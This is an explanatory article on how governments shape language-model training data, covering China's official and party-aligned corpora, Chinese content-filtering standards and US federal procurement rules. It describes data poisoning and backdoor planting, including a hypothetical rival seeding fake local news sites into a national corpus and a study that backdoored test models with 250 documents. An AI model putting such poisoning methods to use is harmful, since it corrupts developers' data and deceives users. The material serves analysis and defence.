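# State-curated training data: how governments can shape or poison AI models

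## What does it mean for a state to curate training data?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, a piece at a time, what is likely to come next. To train one, a developer gathers a very large body of writing, called the corpus, and adjusts the program until its predictions fit that writing. The corpus therefore strongly affects what the model writes about history, law or politics, and governments have begun to influence what goes into it. A state-curated dataset is a training corpus that a government body supplies, commissions, certifies or screens.

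Governments have ordinary reasons to curate training data. Most of the text on the web is in English, models work less well in many other languages, and a national library or ministry may hold material that no company could easily collect. But curation also gives a government influence over what a model learns, and it creates a collection of text that many developers trust and that a hostile party might try to corrupt.

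### How text becomes a model

The work usually starts with crawling, in which software visits web pages, follows their links and saves copies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation, periodically releases batches of these copies for free. Commercial developers mostly don't disclose what they do with the text afterwards, a gap in the evidence that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, published the whole recipe for a family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

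The team began with 104 batches from Common Crawl, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam and adult sites on a blocklist, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and pages without English text. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion, fewer than one in 25 of the original. A small program then gave each remaining document a quality score, which in practice measures how closely it resembles examples that the team had picked as good. The team used the scores to decide which documents to remove and which to repeat. In one setting that the paper illustrates, the worst-scoring 40% of documents are removed and the best 5% appear seven times. The final mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a model processes). Common Crawl pages made up 76.1% of it, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks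 made up 0.04%.

All of this involves judgement. The paper on *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus of three trillion tokens, acknowledges that filters of this kind select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". Since curation already involves many choices, a state's curation should be judged by which choices it makes and whether anyone else can see them.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The program receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the weights, to make the right answer slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, and any stock phrases that recur often enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that how developers curate this data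 greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers turn it into a better one through post-training. They show it sample questions with good answers, then reward the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer and penalise the others. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but that data largely determines the model's manner and which requests it refuses. A few thousand sample answers about a disputed border could plausibly affect the model's answers on the subject more than a much larger number of news articles about it.

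A state can also influence a chatbot's answers through retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when a question arrives and give the pages they find to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A page can affect an answer as soon as a search finds it, whereas a page in a pretraining corpus has no effect until someone trains a model on it, and that effect is then much harder to remove.

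### Four roles for a government

A government can curate training data by supplying a corpus, certifying one, forbidding content, or shaping the public web that AI developers crawl. It may do all of these at once.

**Supplying** means giving text directly to developers, either in bulk for pretraining or as example answers for post-training. China does this on a national scale. In September 2026, its Cyber Security Association released a 120-gigabyte corpus of Chinese internet text (IT之家, *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布*, 2026). A supplier gains more influence when other text is scarce. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, reports that only 0.83% of the documents in one Common Crawl batch passed the filter for German, even though German is a widely spoken language. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 34 European languages that had 9.8 billion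 tokens of Latvian and 397.4 billion of English. To compensate, its developers trained it on the Latvian text more than twice. If a ministry donated an archive to a project like that, the model would train on every page at least twice.

**Certifying** means vouching for a corpus, or making official approval a condition of using one. The government doesn't have to write any of the text. The headline of the IT之家 article presents the Chinese corpus as "trusted" data, a label that is useful to a developer who cannot read millions of documents. Certification can also include a political test. The translator David Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, describes the same corpus as both helping Chinese-language performance and screening for ideology.

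**Forbidding** works mainly through data filters, although a government can also order developers to train refusals into a finished model. It happens in democracies too. Latvia's media regulator restricts access to websites that it links to propaganda, and Bergmanis and colleagues used blocklists of such sites to clean their training data. They still found strongly anti-Ukrainian Russian text, so they went beyond the regulator's site restrictions on their own initiative. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian text. Because this method sorts by topic and ignores the writer's stance, it presumably also deleted Russian-language criticism of the Kremlin.

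**Shaping the public web** requires no contact with any developer. A government publishes a great deal of free text, or suppresses what others would have published, and web crawlers collect what is online for use as training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that, in this way, states already affect models they do not regulate. Much of the material is hard to recognise. It includes state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects. Commercial newspapers and ordinary websites republish this text with the same wording, and a blocklist of official sites will miss those copies.

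Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the part that is on official sites. They searched large cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl for state media, which includes both the BBC and Russia's RT, and labelled each outlet as editorially independent or controlled. Among English pages from state media, the controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The team applied 2025 labels to every year, and some of the rise depends on this choice; with 2022 labels, the figures are 33% and 82%. The last sharp jump began in late 2024, when independent publishers started blocking crawlers, which raised controlled outlets' share without their having to publish more.

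State media of all kinds still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but their share is much higher in some small languages. They supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. A high share does not prove control, though. State media supplied 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from independent broadcasters.

The same pages can also reach a model through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 about 251 disputed territories and gave them state media articles from the countries involved. The models' answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media they received, most strongly when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 test settings and rose in 2. They did not test newer models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

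### Value capture, data poisoning and censorship effects

Three terms describe what can go wrong, and people often blur them.

Value capture here means that a model comes to favour the interests or doctrine of whoever curated its data, without its users choosing this. (The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture* (2024), uses the phrase to mean that a person's rich values give way to a simplified measure, such as a daily step count.) Data poisoning means placing chosen material in training data to change a model's behaviour against its developer's wishes. One form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A censorship effect is a measurable refusal, omission or distortion on topics that a government restricts.

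| | Who acts | Who is deceived | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value capture | Whoever curates the data | Users; sometimes the developer | No |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can get text into the data | The developer, and through it the users | Yes |
| Censorship effect | A government, directly or through developers who obey it | Users, unless the model refuses openly | To restrict the topic, yes; to affect a model, no |

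Intent is the hardest of these to establish. Waight and colleagues compare state media's influence on models to data poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent". A propaganda department writing for newspaper readers in 2015 was unlikely to be thinking about chatbots. The deception of users is easier to see. Brandon Stewart, a co-author, told Princeton SPIA in *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that such models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers who would discount a claim in a state newspaper may not know to do so when a chatbot paraphrases it.

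Censorship effects and poisoning also require different evidence. A researcher can detect a censorship effect by asking a model about restricted topics and comparing its answers with those of other models or with the historical record. Showing that a model was poisoned takes evidence of how text entered its training corpus and why, which a strange answer alone cannot provide.

### Two threats to one corpus

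Imagine a country, Torvania, whose language has few speakers. Its culture ministry assembles a Torvanian National Corpus from newspaper archives, court judgments, schoolbooks and a crawl of local websites. The corpus holds 20 million documents and 20 billion tokens. The ministry certifies its quality and offers it free to any developer. The open web adds perhaps another 5 billion tokens of Torvanian. A foreign company puts both into a training mixture of about six trillion tokens. The ministry's text makes up a third of one percent of the mixture, but 80% of its Torvanian text.

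In the first threat case, the curator shapes the corpus for its own ends. Suppose a dam failed in 1994 and killed several hundred people. Newspapers blamed a minister, but an official inquiry blamed the rain. The ministry includes the inquiry's report in the corpus and leaves out the newspapers from those months. Every document in the corpus is genuine. Years later, a student asks the model in Torvanian why the dam failed, and it answers that rain was the cause, without mentioning that anyone disagreed. The same question in English might get an answer that mentions the accusation against the minister, if the foreign press covered the story.

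That is value capture, and it is also a censorship effect if the government restricts discussion of the dam. If the ministry's archivists had instead skipped those newspapers because the scans were illegible, the student would get the same answer. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the corpus's provenance, the record of where the data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Here, the ministry under suspicion keeps that record.

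In the second case, an outsider corrupts a corpus that others trust. A rival government wants Torvanians to believe that a neighbouring country sabotaged the dam. It has no access to the ministry, but the ministry's crawler collects local websites, and the rival runs several that look like local news. Some real outlets appear to have similar aims. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on state-backed outlets whose main purpose is often "infecting the AI models with false claims". The dam is a promising subject for the rival because it is a data void, meaning that few reliable sources cover it. The ministry's own deletions may have helped create that void.

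The rival could also plant a backdoor that leaves every ordinary answer unchanged. This might take very little text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple backdoor in test models with 250 documents, which would be one in every 80,000 documents in the Torvanian corpus. In this case the ministry is a victim and would want to find the planted pages. Until it does, its certificate covers them too, and a developer who would have checked an anonymous crawl carefully may use the official corpus unchecked.

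## How does China supply and certify training data?

The Cyber Security Association is China's closest equivalent to Torvania's culture ministry. It builds an official corpus with technology companies, under the guidance of the central cyberspace authority, which regulates the Chinese internet. Several other state bodies also supply text, including newspapers that want models to repeat the party's positions and a science library that wants them trained on research papers. Separate standards set out what any training corpus may contain.

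### Why build official corpora?

Chinese researchers usually give scarcity as the reason for supplying training data. *CCI3.0-HQ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that Chinese is underrepresented on the web, which limits the size of open Chinese datasets. *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (Li, Feng and Huang, 2025), published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concludes that the country's corpora fall short in quantity and quality and proposes a national platform to run them. People outside official projects make the same complaint. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets that researchers at a university and a private company built because good Chinese data was scarce.

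Another explanation is that the text exists but developers cannot access it. In August 2026, Pierson and Wang reported in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, published in The New York Times, that government departments and companies hold large amounts of data in separate silos. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told them that Chinese labs struggle to find enough useful data, and that this is one reason they rely on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

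The push for better Chinese data also has a political reason. Pierson and Wang describe a 2023 study in which researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT in Chinese. The chatbot described Yao Ming, a male basketball player, as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States. The researchers also complained that its comments on China were biased and that it did not dodge political questions. Any user would want the factual error fixed, but the other complaints describe faults only by the standards of a government that wants certain answers. Better Chinese data could address both the error and the political complaints, so the argument that such data is scarce can be made sincerely and still serve a political aim.

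### The basic corpus and its successors

The association's committee on AI safety governance announced the first Chinese basic corpus on 20 December 2023, according to *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* reports that the corpus contains 50 billion tokens in 100 million items. The article compares this with the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2, also from 2023. It concludes that the corpus was probably too small to train a capable model by itself but could be combined with other data or used to help align a model.

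The later versions grew little, if at all. Toolnavs' *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data*, a listing in an AI tools directory and so a weak source, lists version 2.0 at about 120 gigabytes and 38 million items. Version 4.0, which the association released on 15 September 2026 at a national cybersecurity event in Jinan, is also 120 gigabytes.

The association built version 4.0 with CNCERT, the national internet emergency centre, which handles cybersecurity incidents. According to IT之家, the companies that took part were the search company Baidu, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the speech and language company iFlytek, and three data and software firms, Wenge, Kaipuyun and TRS. They pooled the data through a sharing mechanism that the safety committee set up. If silos are the main obstacle, this mechanism may be the most useful part of the project, because it gives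 companies a reason and a channel to share text they would otherwise keep.

The announcement mentions strict and detailed processing measures but gives neither the rules for removing content nor the amount of text each company contributed. To get the data, developers register on the corpus platform on the association's website, pass an identity check, then download the files or contact the association for them.

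At 120 gigabytes, the basic corpus is too small to do much about a general shortage of Chinese text. A Chinese character normally takes up three bytes, so the corpus holds at most about 40 billion characters if it is uncompressed text. Even at one token per character, that would be 0.7% of the training mixture for Olmo 3, an openly documented American model. The corpus would have more influence if developers repeated it during training or used it late in training. They may also want to use it because its text is unlikely to cause trouble with the regulator.

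### The Beijing Academy's larger datasets

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit institute with government backing, publishes a parallel series called Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI). The two series share sponsors. The survey *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024) lists the association's safety committee and Beijing's municipal cyberspace office among the promoters of CCI 2.0. BAAI and its partners collected about 8 terabytes of internet data for it in four months and kept roughly half a terabyte, including web pages, blogs, encyclopaedia entries and exam questions.

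BAAI explains its methods much more fully than the association. To make CCI 3.0, its researchers dropped adult sites and domains that safety standards identify as harmful, then removed duplicates and low-quality pages. To make a smaller, better version, Wang and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct model grade 145,000 random pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades and ran it on about 1.5 billion documents. Pages scoring at least 3 became the new 500-gigabyte dataset.

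The filtering seems to have worked as intended. A small test model trained only on this dataset averaged 0.350 on ten benchmarks, compared with 0.326 for one trained on all of CCI 3.0. But these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they cannot show whether the filter changed the political balance of the text.

CCI 4.0, from 2025, takes up about 35 terabytes, most of it English text from an American dataset derived from Common Crawl. The Chinese web portion is 5.2 terabytes, about 43 times as large as the association's version 4.0. Liu, Wang and colleagues drew most of this portion from more than ten existing open datasets and converted everything to simplified characters (*CCI4.0*, 2025). They then ran a "sensitive word" filter, which deletes passages containing "inappropriate vocabulary".

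Liu and colleagues don't list the words their filter uses. Without the list, an outsider can't tell whether it removes pornography and gambling advertisements or every passage that mentions a banned political subject. They describe this step only for the Chinese text, so a model trained on the whole collection could learn about the same event from a filtered Chinese record and a fuller English one.

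The team also measured how predictable each document was to a language model, since garbled text tends to be unpredictable. Documents on law and government were among the most predictable and those on games were the least, so a single cut-off would have deleted more chat about games than official prose. The team instead removed the least predictable 0.5% within each of 26 subject areas, which limits this possible bias.

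BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* credits 14 organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, with providing Chinese data. Several of these companies train leading Chinese models, so they are likely to use the corpus as well as supply it. Anyone who accepts the terms and agrees to share contact details can download the files from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models and data.

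### Corpora that carry the official line

State news organisations build corpora with an openly political aim. People's Daily Online, the web arm of the Communist Party's newspaper, calls its collection the "mainstream value corpus". In official Chinese usage, mainstream values are those the party promotes. People's Daily (2026) reported in January that the collection held more than 32 million basic texts, 320,000 question-and-answer pairs and 5 million pairs of images and text. The material comes from the newspaper, its website, and party and state documents.

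The question-and-answer pairs probably matter most, and their format suits post-training. Staff write the answers by hand on subjects where models perform poorly, and each answer goes through the three rounds of editing and proofreading that Chinese newspapers use.

Developers can train a model on the corpus or have their chatbot retrieve a "standard answer" from it when a user asks a question, according to NetEase's *总台花4.35亿做AI语料训练，主流价值库成广电新增长点？* (2026). The article, by an entertainment-business outlet, cites People's Daily Online's own application for an official award. An outsider who sees a chatbot repeat a retrieved official phrase might wrongly attribute it to the model's training data.

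Tang Weihong, who heads the research institute of People's Daily Online, said in the January article that the corpus is connected to more than ten major models and corrects their errors effectively. The article doesn't name the models or give any measurements. "Connected" could mean either method.

An alliance of companies and universities has formed around this corpus. People's Daily Online's *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), a report on the alliance's working meeting in June 2026, describes corpora as the fuel of large models and corpus safety as a factor in how AI develops. The alliance launched a platform to help media organisations turn their archives into training data. People's Daily's *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (2026) explains that China Telecom's cloud business supplies the computing power, iFlytek and the academic database CNKI supply tools for cleaning and labelling text, and Peking University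 works on standards.

The Shanghai United Media Group has gone further by sorting the news text in its own mainstream value corpus under the twelve official "core socialist values", such as prosperity, democracy and harmony, and labelling each item's sentiment. NetEase reports that developers can use these labels to detect or train a model's political direction automatically. In October 2026, the group obtained intellectual property certificates for this corpus and two others, which allow it to trade the corpora or borrow against them. The certificates cover ownership and do not certify that the text is accurate.

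China Media Group, the state broadcaster, may become a bigger supplier. Between 19 August and 19 October 2026, it published nine procurement notices for an "AI corpus project" with a total budget of 463 million yuan. Of this, 435 million yuan, the figure in NetEase's headline, is for hardware such as computing and storage equipment, and 28 million is for software and services. The notices cover planned purchases and tenders, so they do not show how much the broadcaster has spent. They also do not specify which programmes or transcripts it will include.

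The article argues that the broadcaster must intend to supply outside developers, because its own journalists would need only a tool to search the archive. A provincial broadcaster in Guangdong budgeted only 950,000 yuan for such a tool. This comparison gives the argument some support, but a national video archive would cost far more to process whatever its purpose.

### Scientific and industrial corpora

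The National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built the AoCang corpus with almost 100 research institutes to supply AI systems with reliable data for research in all major disciplines, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). They unveiled it in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and named it after a state granary of the Qin dynasty. In October, the library launched an alliance around the project, along with corpus standards, a community platform and an English-language journal, according to Guangming Daily's *科研需要AI，AI需要什么* (2026).

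Scientific and ideological purposes can be distinguished by what counts as a mistake. If AoCang contains a wrong melting point, a chemist anywhere can repeat the measurement and show the error. In the mainstream value corpus, an answer can be a mistake because it departs from the party's position, and the party decides whether it does. A scientific corpus can still leave out inconvenient work, such as research on the origins of an epidemic, but its usefulness depends on results that foreigners can check.

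A single state institution can supply both political and industrial material. The state news agency Xinhua runs Xinhua Yudian, an AI service for current affairs built on a corpus of more than a trillion characters. Xinhua's *“新华语典”携手多方共建工业互联网语料底座* (2026) presents the service as guided by mainstream values and lists a database of sensitive words among its components. In September 2026, the same operation started a project to collect industrial data in Liaoning province with partners including a bank, an energy group and a refrigeration company. CGTN (2025) reported that China Media Group and the national trade union federation had agreed to build a "national-level" corpus on craftsmanship as part of a publicity agreement. That corpus could hold both welding instructions and stories about model workers. A developer would need to inspect the documents, because the supplier's name would not show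 their purpose.

### The rules for training data

China regulates training data through its rules for finished services. In 2023, seven government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which require services to reflect core socialist values. A developer covered by the filing system must register its service with the regulator and submit a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the details of that assessment. The developer can hire someone else to carry out the assessment or do it itself, in which case the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal review must sign the report.

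The committee later developed this document into a full national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The process for training data is as follows.

Before collecting data, the developer takes a random sample from each proposed source, which can be a website's domain, a company that provides data or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the material again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data with keyword lists, automatic classifiers and human checks, and a final test measures what remains.

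| Check | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection | No number set | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Each source, after collection | No number set | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% must pass |
| Filtered data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% must pass |

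The data consists of text, images, audio and video. A text corpus can pass the human check with up to 160 unwanted items among 4,000. The check measures how common unwanted content is, so it may easily miss a small number of planted documents.

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. Many would appear in most countries' rules, including terrorism, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. Others are listed to protect the political system, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. Developers should update it every week. They can apply the 29 categories broadly or narrowly, but deleting too much is usually safer for them because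 the standard caps the amount of bad content but doesn't limit how much good content they delete.

A developer that needs foreign text must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which are major sources of Chinese writing that mainland censors do not control. The 2024 document banned any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The data section of the 2025 standard does not repeat this ban, although its category for other legally prohibited content may have much the same effect.

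TC260 required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second sample has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't satisfy the regulator by making the model refuse every political question. The model must discuss these subjects without breaking the content rules, and a supply of officially edited answers, like those from People's Daily Online, would make that easier. The filing rules may create more demand for such corpora than the shortage of Chinese text does.

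The 2025 standard does not exempt official data from these checks. It applies the same limits to any data provider or open dataset, and it requires developers to filter all training data. But CNCERT, Baidu and iFlytek helped draft the standard and also helped build version 4.0 of the basic corpus, so they are well placed to produce text that passes.

It is unclear how strictly anyone enforces the standard. In its introduction to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questions whether the tougher measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard, which could mean that its requirements are practical for large developers or that they are easy to meet.

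A companion standard deals specifically with data for pretraining and fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Its draft, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), is more useful against tampering because it asks for detailed provenance. A developer would have to:

- attach a source to every item, such as the web address or the name of the dataset and its supplier
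- log how it collected, processed and used the data, so that an investigator could trace each important step
- record the version of the AI model that wrote any machine-generated text, and when the developer obtained it

The draft lists data poisoning as a risk and uses the same sample sizes and pass rates as the main standard. An assessor would check the source labels on at least 100 items from each type of source. The government issued the final version in April 2025, but by that November CSET had found no public copy of the full text. Some of the draft's requirements may therefore have changed.

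To address poisoning, the 2025 standard tells developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find, for example by further training. It doesn't specify a test or a pass mark for backdoors, though it gives precise numbers for unlawful content.

A draft rule from December 2025 on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, would tie data more closely to politics by asking providers to use datasets that fit core socialist values. It would also ask them to protect the datasets against poisoning. Any final version may differ.

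### Supplying data to other countries

China also wants foreign developers to use its data. Pierson and Wang report that the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, published a plan in 2026 to make the country a data powerhouse by the end of 2028. The plan proposes high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles, and calls for sharing them worldwide. At the Shanghai conference in July, China promised dozens of developing countries data to help them build their own AI systems.

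WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a dataset from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is already available on international sharing sites. It covers law, history, medicine, literature and current affairs, and its makers designed it to agree with "mainstream Chinese values". Besides Chinese, it comes in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. BAAI lists WanJuan among the sources of another collection, CCI 4.0, so a foreign developer could train on WanJuan text without choosing it by name.

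Tang says that People's Daily Online helps countries of the global South build their own corpora to protect cultural diversity. The examples in the January article are modest: a model about fruit for Southeast Asia and an assistant for trade and tourism with Arab countries.

Analysts disagree somewhat about the main motive. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The New York Times that free datasets help tie developing countries to Chinese technology and that the wider goal is to make the world safer for the party. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute worried that authoritarian states would gain more power over chatbots' values. But Lu said Beijing's top priority is removing the obstacles to sharing data at home. The 2028 plan fits both accounts. Most of the fields that Pierson and Wang mention have little to do with propaganda, but a government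 that wanted only industrial progress would not need to align a dataset of history and current affairs with its values.

A free dataset would probably have more effect abroad in languages with less text online, such as Thai or Vietnamese, than in English. A government could also influence foreign users indirectly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese developers release many such models, and foreign users who download them would also get whatever the models learned from the official corpora.

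### How much do developers use these corpora?

Nobody has published a reliable account of which models are trained on this data. The association requires users to register, so it presumably knows who has downloaded the basic corpus, but its announcement of version 4.0 doesn't give the number of users or name any model trained on any version. People's Daily Online doesn't identify the ten or more models it claims. Xinhua says it has signed customers in all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions, but they are customers of its current-affairs service and might not train models.

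BAAI's Hugging Face page for CCI 4.0 showed 3,309 downloads in a month, one of the few public counts. That figure might include students and repeated downloads by the same person, and it excludes downloads from BAAI's own site and the Chinese platform ModelScope. One download by a large developer could also matter more than all the others combined.

The quantity of official data is also a poor guide to how much text is available for training language models. The head of the National Data Administration said in March 2026 that China had built more than 100,000 high-quality datasets by the end of 2025, totaling more than 890 petabytes. That is more than 7 million times the size of the basic corpus, so almost all of it must be other material, and much of that is probably video, images or industrial records that would never be used to train a language model. NetEase similarly gives the size of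 the mainstream value corpus as more than 300 terabytes, but its 30 billion characters of text would fill only about 0.09 terabytes.

Zheng and Yang (2026) note in *人工智能就绪的公共语料库* that scholars have paid little attention to how to govern public corpora for AI. They propose judging such a corpus by its openness, fairness of access, shared creation and legitimacy, as well as by whether a developer can train on it. The association's basic corpus would do poorly on openness, because the public can't see the rules its builders applied or a list of what they removed.

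## Which other governments supply or set terms for training data?

China's government supplies text, writes rules for what a corpus may contain and requires safety assessments of finished services. Other governments usually do only part of this. The United States puts political conditions on the language models its agencies buy and is preparing federal scientific data for AI training. European and Asian governments mostly pay for text and models in languages that companies cover poorly. A government that controls the text can change what a model learns without outsiders noticing, while one that only buys models has to get a developer to change them.

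### Conditions on what American agencies buy

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

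The order gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, which few people would defend as history. But the order's idea of neutrality is not itself neutral. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an example of dogma, and it counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Researchers study both concepts and disagree about them. If a model fairly summarized the research on whether unconscious bias affects hiring, its answer would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official could still call it ideological. The order doesn't explain how to settle such a case.

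The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. A company that doesn't sell to federal agencies can ignore it, whereas China's rules apply to services offered to the public.

The White House budget office (OMB) set out the details in December 2025 in its guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. New requests for bids on language models must include contract terms on the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, resources for users, a channel for feedback, and a summary document about the model, system or data.

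An agency that wants more assurance can ask about:

- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy
- the kinds of output that the developer's filters block
- results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of prompts on political topics
- any training that took place outside the United States
- changes that the developer made to comply with another government's rules

The last item could reveal whether a developer had adjusted a model to pass China's content tests, but only if an agency asks for it. None of these requests requires a vendor to hand over its training corpus, so agencies will judge most models by their outputs and by what vendors disclose. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued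 a letter applying the principles to its own purchases.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. Its March draft named DEI as a dogma and told contractors to use only American AI systems. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that a June redraft dropped the reference to DEI. The redraft also replaced the ban on foreign systems with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US companies. Even so, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

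GSA weakened the wording again before the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively.

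The government still kept considerable power. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. The softer wording may matter less than how officials design the tests.

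The clause also gives developers a small reason to publish their data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a "Fully Open Model" as one whose code, parameters and training data anyone can inspect. A main contractor does not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to such a model. This exception does not cover open-weight models whose training data is private.

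The Pentagon took a different approach in a memo dated 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes template contract language that still applies both principles. Compliance is mandatory under the memo, but each branch can adapt the language to the risks of a purchase. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and to the Army could therefore face a duty to be accurate in one contract and ideologically neutral in the other.

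These rules could affect models outside government because the American industry is concentrated. Jernite, Chen and colleagues argue in *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, that federal pressure on one or two leading developers can spread through the industry. A developer might decide that training one model for everybody is cheaper than maintaining a federal version, and then a clause written for agencies would change the answers that students and journalists get. It could also meet the terms without changing the trained weights, by giving only the federal version a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). The order and the guidance permit either approach.

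### Federal data for scientific models

The American government has more direct control over the data it owns. Hendrix (2025) reports that the administration called scientific datasets a "national strategic asset" in its AI Action Plan and promised to lead the creation of the world's largest and best collection. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that uses AI to speed up research.

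The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the department to build a platform that joins supercomputers, AI tools and federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train AI agents that test hypotheses and scientific foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt to particular problems. Within 120 days, the energy secretary had to identify the first data and models for the platform. This included work on standardising them and tracking their provenance. The secretary also had to plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies.

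Outside partners must pass vetting and follow rules on security, privacy and exports. The order requires provenance tracking but doesn't require the department to publish the records. The department may therefore be able to trace a faulty dataset when an outside scientist using the finished model cannot.

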